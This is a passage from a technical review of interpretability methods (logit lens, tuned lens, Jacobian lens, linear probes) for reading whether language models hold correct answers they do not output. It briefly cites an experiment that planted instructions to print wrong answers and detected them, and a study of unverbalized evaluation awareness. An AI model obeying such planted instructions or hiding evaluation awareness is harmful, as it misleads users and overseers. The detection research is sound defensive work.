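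Halawi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Removing only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy on swapped labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing whole layers. Removing only the late MLPs raised it to 38.0%. They suspected "false induction heads", attention heads that look back at earlier examples of the same category and copy their labels. They used a toy dataset to score every head on how strongly it attended to such labels, then picked the top five. Setting these five to zero shrank the accuracy gap between correct and swapped prompts by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, with little loss on correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped.

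The lens can also decode a single head's output. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 points more than the correct label's, whereas for random sets of five heads the difference was about zero. But only the removal experiment shows that these heads contribute to the errors. The remaining 61% of the gap may come from heads that the search missed. Part of it may also be an artefact, since setting a head to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

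A more recent experiment found a sharper change across layers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed models eight descriptions all labeled "cat" and then described a dog. All six models gave the correct label at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, and in none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it, but this interpretation is less certain than that of the earlier experiment.

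The score covers only items whose answer is "dog", so a lens biased toward the token "dog" at layers 9 to 11, whatever the input, would also score 100%. Results from the comparison condition, which had equal numbers of both labels, make this plausible. The lens was again right nearly 100% of the time in the middle layers, yet accuracy ended at 49%, about what guessing between two labels would give. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions removes any bias in the lens, since both use the same lens and the same target token. That holds for the difference between the conditions, but the claim that the model had computed the answer rests on the 100% score itself. Decoding items whose answer is "cat" at the same layers would show whether the lens has this bias.

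In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found leanings of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, using a lens with a learned correction to follow the answer options through the layers. The options moved into the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the choice between them came later. On sentiment questions, the decoded ranking favoured "positive" until the last layer on average, and on a multiple-choice exam it leaned towards option A in the middle layers. Scoring only the questions whose answer was "positive" would therefore make the model appear to have the right answer early on.

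### Counting letters

When a prompt contains false examples, the rival answer comes from those examples. Models also make errors on simple questions with no misleading text, such as the familiar task of counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and read off the most probable next token. They tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with and without instruction tuning. The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the answers 1, 2 and 3.

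Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Yet classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered the letter count with more than 80% accuracy at the last token of the word, in most layers of every model. Datta and colleagues infer that the models encode the right count but fail to use it, and they used the lens to find where it is lost.

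Their measure is a probability gap:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

They computed it before and after the attention and MLP parts of each layer, so that each change has a specific source. Over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, the gap grew mainly at the end of the network:

| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | about 4% | negligible |
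| Attention, last layer | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| MLP, last layer | about 8% | about 7.5% |

The last layer's attention contributes the most in one model and very little in the other, so a universal suppression mechanism is unlikely. Only the last MLP contributes a similar amount in both. These are averages over a small sample, and individual prompts varied widely. The pattern was much the same in the larger and instruction-tuned versions of these models, all of which date from 2024.

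Datta and colleagues describe these parts as suppressing the correct answer. Their gap cannot show this, because it also grows when only the wrong answer's logit rises. In the Canberra example, the gap goes from 0.26 − 0.70 = −0.44 at layer 20 to 0.87 − 0.12 = 0.75 at the output, although Canberra's probability did not fall relative to that of any word except Sydney.

Something similar may have happened in Qwen. The paper reports that the model's last layer raised the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%. If this and the figures in the table are all percentage points, the gap between the habitual and correct answers grew by only 9 + 8 = 17 points in that layer, so the correct answer must also have gained about 13 points. That would mean the last layer mainly raised the probability of numbers in general, and of "1" in particular, rather than suppressing the correct count. This is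 uncertain because the paper doesn't explain clearly how it calculated the 30%.

The high classifier scores come from the last token of the word, but the model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, where classifier accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. Some of the information may therefore never have reached the position the lens reads, in which case no layer suppressed it there. An activation-patching test, which copied activations between prompts, gives the suppression account some separate support. One attention head in Qwen's last layer made the output worse when the researchers copied its activation from a prompt where the model favoured the correct count.

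### What the lens cannot read

A low reading is weak evidence that an answer is absent, especially in the first half of the network, because middle layers often store information in a form that the unembedding decodes poorly. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens decodes the middle layers with only 5 to 8% accuracy, while a learned correction for each layer raises this to 30 to 36%, so the plain lens was missing information that was present. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

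One of nostalgebraist's examples shows the same problem when the model predicts correctly. GPT-2 read a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" had appeared once and was about to appear again. It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low under the lens until the last few layers. The model must have kept some representation of "plasma" to copy it, so the low ranks in earlier layers reflect the limits of the readout.

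High readings can mislead too, because the lens systematically favours certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once with the lens at a given layer and once at the model's output, which would give the same averages if the lens were unbiased. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. If the correct answer is a favoured token, it will seem present in the middle layers on every prompt, including those where it would be wrong.

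How well the lens works also depends on the model. It gave reasonable results for GPT-2 but poor ones for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. If a researcher decodes such a model at the position of the word "Canberra" and finds "Canberra" ranked first, that is not evidence that the model is predicting the capital of Australia. When a study uses the lens to compare retained probability between two models, the difference may therefore mainly reflect how readable each model's layers are.

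Different readouts also disagree about individual failures. Ruscio and Thompson found that, across their eight models, the correct token still outscored similar wrong answers under the logit lens in 23 to 42% of failed runs. A lens with a learned correction gave broadly similar totals, but both lenses flagged only 36 to 59% of the failures that at least one of them flagged. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the result for any particular question.

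The logit lens scores only the next token at one position, so for "New York City" it can follow "New" but not the whole name. The number of tokens in an answer also affects how early its first token becomes the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which each token first ranked highest, using only facts that Pythia-6.9B recalled correctly. One-token answers ranked first at about layer 15 of 32. For three-token answers, the first token ranked first at about layer 27. The second and third tokens, which the model predicts after seeing the ones before them, did so at about layers 20 and 12. A first-token probability near zero at layer 20 is therefore normal for a long answer, even when the model goes on to answer correctly. Retained probabilities for short and long answers should be averaged separately.

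The last limitation is that a lens reading is correlational, as Barez and colleagues note, even when the lens reads a layer perfectly. Halawi and colleagues argue that a high lens reading is more meaningful than a high score from a trained classifier, because the lens uses only directions that the model itself decodes at the last layer. This is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the limitation, because the model doesn't decode those directions at an earlier layer such as layer 20.

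### Late falls in normal processing

Even a real fall in the last layers can be part of normal processing. In Lad and colleagues' four-stage account, the final stage is "residual sharpening", in which the model removes features it no longer needs and adjusts its confidence. Among MLP neurons, they distinguished prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a small set of tokens, from suppression neurons, which lower them. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and in the last few layers suppression neurons outnumbered them in every model examined.

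In some Pythia models, the decoded distribution became more spread out in the last layers, which suggests that these layers were reducing overconfidence. A correct answer's probability could then drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and the answer would remain the top prediction. Swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models wrecked their predictions, so the models do need these layers.

Rana's experiments are a clear case where a late fall is what the user wants. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, had to complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" with a single word. Each prompt appeared once unchanged and once with an instruction not to use the expected word, here "Paris". The most informative prompts are those where the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction.

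| Final probability of the forbidden word's first token | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the model obeyed | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Prompts where the model disobeyed | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The lens showed almost no probability for the forbidden word up to layer 21 (counting from 0), and then a steep rise. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell in the last two layers. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising. The late fall here is the model following its instructions, but someone who saw only that curve and knew that Paris is the capital of France could think the model had the right answer and lost it in the last layers.

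Rana also split the word's final logit into the contributions from each part of the network. On the prompts where the model obeyed, the last layer's attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 points, but the layer's MLP raised it by 9.7. The word's probability fell even though the last layer added about 8.5 points to its logit, presumably because the layer added even more to the alternatives. This is the Canberra pattern in a real model. On the prompts where the model disobeyed, the attention lowered the word's logit by 0.8 points and the MLP raised it by 12.4.

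A late drop in the correct answer's probability is therefore informative only when compared with the drop in successful runs of the same kind. If the probability drops by 0.3 over the last layers in failed runs and by 0.25 in successful ones, ordinary processing accounts for most of the drop in the failed runs.

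## Lenses fitted to each layer: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens can miss an answer that a middle layer stores in a different format from the final layer. Two later methods try to fix this by applying a fitted matrix to the hidden state before the unembedding. The tuned lens fits the matrix so that each layer predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, fits it to the average effect of a layer's hidden state on the final hidden state. The choice of lens matters when the model is wrong, because a tuned lens that predicts the output well will then predict the wrong answer.

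### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair two weaknesses. The later layers' additions, which the logit lens leaves out, may be far from zero on average. The format of the hidden states also drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the last one. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned vector $b_\ell$ in place of the missing additions, and multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to undo the drift:

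$$q_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds another vector. Each layer has its own map, which is the same for every prompt. In a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, each matrix contains about 17 million numbers.

Training adjusts the map until $q_\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$ on ordinary text. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

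$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_{\ell,i}}$$

The divergence grows when $q_\ell$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. In the Canberra example, the logit lens gave Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.26 at layer 20, while the output gave them 0.12 and 0.87, so the divergence is about 1.2 bits.

The map starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Training uses only the model's outputs and no list of correct answers, so the lens has no labels from which to learn facts that the model lacks.

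In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens. Its readings also had lower perplexity (they gave the actual next token a higher probability on average) at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Low bias alone does not make a lens informative. A lens that ignored the prompt and always returned each token's average output probability would have no bias, but it would be useless for finding out whether the model has learned the capital of Australia.

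### How a prediction of the output can hide a retained answer

On the Canberra prompt, the training objective penalises the lens for giving Canberra a high probability at layer 20, which is the result a researcher hopes to find. The divergence at that layer is zero only if the lens gives Sydney 0.87 and Canberra 0.12. Suppose the layer-20 state contains a strong link between Australia and its largest city, and that this link usually leads the model to write "Sydney". The lens can learn to assign Sydney a high probability at layer 20, before the model's own layers have raised it. Canberra's probability would then stay low at every layer, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the answer had never been present.

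Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic observed this kind of skipping ahead in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They compared the lenses on a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. It placed "Mars" only further down its list, although the logit lens and the J-lens each ranked "Mars" first at some layers. The model answered correctly here, but the tuned lens's training objective doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

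The tuned lens only tends to skip ahead, because each layer uses the same affine map for every prompt. Belrose and colleagues repeated Halawi and colleagues' experiment, which puts wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, on three models that the logit lens reads poorly. Under the tuned lens, accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at roughly 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the output, so the lens did not hide the better answers. One likely reason is that swapped labels are rare in ordinary text, and the lens therefore did not learn their effect. The lens could much more easily learn to predict a common misconception that a model repeats whenever the subject comes up, and it would then be more likely to hide the correct answer.

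The tuned lens can also overstate what the model has computed. If the model usually completes sentences about capitals correctly, the lens may learn to turn "capital" and "Australia" into "Canberra", and do so even on a run where the model never combined the two. A high tuned-lens reading therefore suggests that the information needed for the answer is present, but the answer itself may not be.

The tuned lens can still show that a run is unusual. Belrose and colleagues inserted an instruction to print a particular wrong answer into prompts, which reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 67% to zero. An outlier detector that used the answers' tuned-lens probabilities across layers separated normal prompts from altered ones perfectly (AUC 1.00). With the logit lens, the AUC was 0.61. But a standard detector that used one middle layer's hidden states, without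 a lens, also scored 1.00.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in July 2026. It measures how the final state would change if an earlier hidden state changed slightly, rather than which outputs usually follow that hidden state. It represents these effects with a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state rises as entry $j$ of the earlier state rises.

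The fitting procedure computes this table for a thousand 128-token sequences of generic text and takes the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over the sequences, over every position $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The usual decoding then follows:

$$\text{J-lens}_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

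If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the formula for the logit lens. The structure of the residual stream explains the connection. The final state is $h_\ell + U(h_\ell)$, where $U$ stands for everything that later layers add. At a single position, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial U}{\partial h_\ell}$$

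The logit lens keeps only the identity $I$. The J-lens also includes the hidden state's average influence on what the later layers write. No layers follow the last one, so the two lenses agree there.

For example, suppose a model has only two entries per hidden state, and the unembedding takes Canberra's logit from the first. If layer 20 stores Canberra in the second entry, as $(0, 3)$, the logit lens gives Canberra a logit of 0. If raising the second entry at layer 20 by 1 raises the first entry of the final state by 0.8 on average, the J-lens turns $(0, 3)$ into $(2.4, 3)$. Ignoring normalisation, this gives Canberra a logit of 2.4.

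Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he explains why derivatives should work better here than a map trained to predict. A trained map picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers have not yet computed. A derivative measures the effect of a change in the state that is too small to trigger that later computation, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

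Because the average includes later positions, a high score means that the state makes a word more likely at this position or a later one. "Canberra" might rank high because it is a candidate for the next word, or because the model tends to produce it a sentence later. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore came from including later tokens, but including them also makes the J-lens a less direct measure of whether the right answer was a candidate for the next word.

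A single average Jacobian can also hide differences in how the model uses a state in different contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results.

### Finding unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The tasks included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyme planning and translation. For each prompt, they checked whether the concept was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results over many values of $k$.

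| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | nothing | the model's final output | average effect on final states |
| Finding unspoken steps | second | worst | best on all six sets |
| Predicting the model's next token | better than the J-lens at most layers | best at every layer | worst |

The J-lens beat the logit lens modestly on two-step questions and word associations, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. In both sets, the lens read a position, such as a full stop or a line break, where the next token carried little information about the task.

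The differences also depended on depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, no lens gave meaningful readings. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the J-lens found concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. After about 62%, the logit lens began to find them too, and in the last few layers all three lenses converged on the next token. Comparing lenses only in the last quarter of a network would therefore show little benefit from the J-lens.

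Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the J-lens finds. The lens assigns each token a direction in the hidden state, so a researcher can swap the amounts of two directions without changing the rest of the state. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the substituted concept's answer the top output in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

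To check whether the swap works only because the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", the researchers compared it with directly exchanging the two answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. On the two-step questions, removing J-lens directions also changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

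These are good reasons to prefer the J-lens for finding content that a model does not write down. But the experiments don't show how often it would detect a retained correct answer, which is a somewhat different target. The model uses the spider as a step toward its answer, whereas it may have no further use for a correct answer once it favors another one.

### When the Jacobian lens finds nothing

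The Jacobian lens (J-lens) misses some information that the model uses, so a word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length, yet almost no number words appeared in the J-lens. When they asked the model for the length, numbers appeared at many positions and it answered correctly.

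Gurnee and colleagues distinguish "automatic" tasks like this from flexible reasoning, which depends much more on the directions that the J-lens finds. They count one-step factual recall as automatic. Most questions used to measure retained answers, such as naming the capital of Australia, are one-step recall. An empty J-lens reading on such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

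*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in open models, the lens favours directions that grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. If so, a signal for the right answer that appears briefly at a single position may be hard to detect with the lens.

Like the other lenses, the J-lens works with single tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, its top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext". The share of concepts it found fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the hidden states just before each word. It performed about equally well on long and short words, but it sometimes anticipated the model's output, as the tuned lens does. For names such as "New York City", a researcher must therefore choose between a lens that shows only a fragment and one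 that may anticipate the output.

### Replications on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 text samples. They reproduced the results on translation and misspelled words. They also count word associations as a success despite low scores, because in the examples they inspected, the relevant words ranked well above others. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

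The results on two-step questions were less clear. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations overlap, so swapping "France" could be a weak way of swapping "Paris". He was still persuaded that the J-lens is better than the logit lens, though he expects it to produce many false positives and recommends it for generating hypotheses more than for confirming them.

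Smaller tests on other models also give mixed results. *J-Space* (2026) gives one example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about an animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 under the J-lens, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 under the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed content in Minerva-7B. In the middle layers, the J-lens detected it on four prompts where the logit lens did not, and the reverse never happened. Four cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). In the early layers the split was six to four, which looks like noise.

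The choice of which words to look for can matter as much as the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings to predict whether a model would emit a particular marker. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised it to 0.717. For factual questions, the equivalent choice is which wordings to count as correct.

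The worst result for the J-lens comes from an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. For each of 60 prompts, the test recorded where each lens ranked the model's top output token. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and virtually tied at the other, where the ranks were 220 and 221.

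This is not a fair test of whether the J-lens reveals unspoken content, because it measures how well a lens predicts the next token, and Anthropic's own comparison had already found the J-lens to be the worst at that. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works reasonably well, and models this small may have few unspoken intermediate steps to find.

The fit may also have been poor. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text reduced the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Nanda's group skipped the first four tokens when fitting Qwen because their hidden states were unusually large. The lens therefore seems sensitive to which positions are included.

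Two parts of the GPT-2 result are harder to dismiss. Even the best-fitted J-lens ranked the output token far lower than the logit lens did. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, even though its average includes later positions for this purpose. The output token's rank is an unfair test of the J-lens as a detector of hidden concepts, but it is close to what matters for retained probability, which is how strongly the model favours a particular answer as its next word. A correct answer that the J-lens ranks 400th in GPT-2 could be the model's first choice.

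Anyone who downloads a published lens should check which version of the model it was fitted to. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that yield to a majority, refitted the J-lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma because the published lens was fitted to the base model. Tuned lenses seem to transfer well between versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues applied one trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model derived from it. On general text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna did. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

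### Do different readouts agree?

One way to check a lens is to have the model decode its own hidden state. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, a researcher copies a hidden state from the run being studied into a second run with a different prompt. The second prompt might contain a few words paired with themselves, such as "cat → cat" and "hello → hello", followed by a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's state, and the remaining layers process it. If the model then writes "Canberra", the copied state contained enough information to produce that word.

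Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used this method to check the logit lens on written reasoning. They wanted to know at which step a model had settled on an answer, and counted it as settled once the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They compared this with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks:

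| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| The two methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses answers but almost never produces false positives. The final-layer figures give some support for this. The middle-layer figures are less informative, because they would look the same if the lens had never detected an answer there. It would then match Patchscopes whenever Patchscopes detected nothing, and it could not produce a false positive. The lens plausibly did detect nothing in the middle layers, since in Llama 3.1 8B more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13% of the layers.

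It is also unclear whether the logit lens missed the answer in the remaining quarter of cases, because Patchscopes passes the copied state through further layers, which can compute more from it. If the state contains only "Australia" and "capital", those layers might retrieve "Canberra", and Patchscopes would then find an answer that the original run had not yet computed.

In the same study, the tuned lens agreed with the logit lens even more closely, on at least 99.2% of classifications in each of four combinations of model and benchmark. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found little difference when it replaced one lens with the other in an exploratory check on 100 prompts. But both comparisons use summary results, which can match even when the lenses give different results for individual tokens. If each lens gives "no answer yet" at 98% of steps, the two agree at 96% or more even if they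 never find an answer at the same step. Ruscio and Thompson avoided this problem by counting only failures that at least one lens flagged, and they found much lower agreement.

Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens and the logit lens favor very different tokens in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. Under the tuned lens, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final outputs. Under the logit lens, most of the top early predictions were tokens outside the thousand most common. A correct answer such as "Canberra" could therefore start with a better rank under the logit lens simply because it is a rare word.

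Gupta and colleagues think the tuned-lens pattern reflects the model itself making statistical guesses before it has processed the context. As evidence, they retrained the lens after cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a simpler explanation in Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from its constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. Without that vector, its readings were nearly identical to the logit lens's. The retraining experiment can't decide between the two explanations, because it reduces one word's weight in training but doesn't test whether the readings depend on the prompt.

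### Probability or rank?

All three lenses end in a softmax, so their outputs sum to 1. The tuned lens comes closest to giving a real probability, but it is a forecast of the model's output. If the lens is well calibrated, a reading of 0.3 for Canberra at layer 20 means that the model's final probability for Canberra averages about 0.3 across similar states. If the final probability is instead 0.12, it is lower than the lens forecast. This comparison is useful, but the 0.3 is not the share of the answer that the model still "had" at layer 20.

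A logit-lens value is an output probability only for a shortened network that nobody trained, and the lens's bias makes the absolute values unreliable. Comparing the same token at the same layer in failed and successful runs is safer because both share much of the bias.

J-lens values should serve only as ranks or relative scores. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading them as next-token predictions and interprets them as what the model could go on to say. The final normalisation also discards the overall size of $J_\ell h_\ell$, so how strongly the softmax favours the top word depends partly on a scale the model learned for its own final states. A J-lens "probability" of 0.4 therefore has no clear meaning.

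Even ranks can be misleading on their own, because common words can rank high whatever the prompt. In the GPT-2 test, both lenses added a fixed term to each token's score, and this term had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. As with Hits@k, the correct answer should be compared with similar wrong answers, which here should also be about equally common words. If Canberra ranks 12th at layer 20 and other capitals typically rank around 15th, the layer may contain only the idea of a capital city.

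## Classifiers trained on hidden states, and what they add to the output probabilities

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on hidden states from answers already labelled correct or incorrect. It can score answers of any length and use any direction in the hidden state that separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones. A lens, by contrast, translates a hidden state into vocabulary tokens, so it scores only one token at a time and can miss an answer that the layer stores in another form. However, because a probe can use any direction that separates the labelled answers, it can also learn cues unrelated to the fact, such as the length of an answer.

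### What a probe's score means

To score a candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$, the researcher runs the model over the question followed by the answer and saves a hidden state $h(q,a)$. A linear probe then computes

$$s(q,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(q,a) + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from training on other questions. They are not part of the model.

The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability that the model assigns to the answer. The probe makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each candidate, so five rival answers could all score 0.9. The scores also depend on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on equal numbers of each, but incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 among their test candidates. Changing $b$ would raise or lower every score without changing their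 order, so only the ranking is informative. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the model uses the direction $w$. Testing that requires an intervention.

### Hidden knowledge as a better ranking

Gekhman and colleagues build their definition of knowledge on rankings. For one question and one way of scoring answers, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

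Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its internal computations has a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B. P(True) comes from showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and comparing the logits of the two reply options.

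| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure, while "Volvo" ranks above two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but its six scores add up to only 0.66, and a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every answer, including the correct ones.

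The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, each with a single right answer that is hard to guess. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The candidates for each question were the greedy answer and 1,000 samples, plus the true answer from the dataset if no sample matched it. Another language model graded the candidates, because exact matching missed 60 to 81% of the correct ones.

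Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one sampled at a temperature of 2. If a researcher instead labels a model's answers to all questions as right or wrong, most of the right ones come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. A probe could then learn to detect questions the model can answer, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

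The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score for every combination of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70), with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every setting, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing it. Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for it.

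For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe gave the top rank to a true answer that the model had never generated. The share falls to 7.2% if that answer's output probability must also be below 0.01. A random ranking would very rarely put the true answer first, since the spouse questions had more than 200 candidates each on average.

Choosing the sample with the highest probe score improved accuracy modestly, to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the one with the highest output probability and 21.2% for greedy decoding. Accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing true answers to the candidates, but a user can't do this without already knowing the answer.

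### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their main example is Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES whenever they asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The invalid conclusions differed from valid ones by a single edit, such as an added "not". A probe trained on hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin of YES over NO, which involves no training.

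The model always said YES because its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The fitted cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. To check that it would work on new material, Villuri and colleagues fitted it on 29 of the dataset's 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

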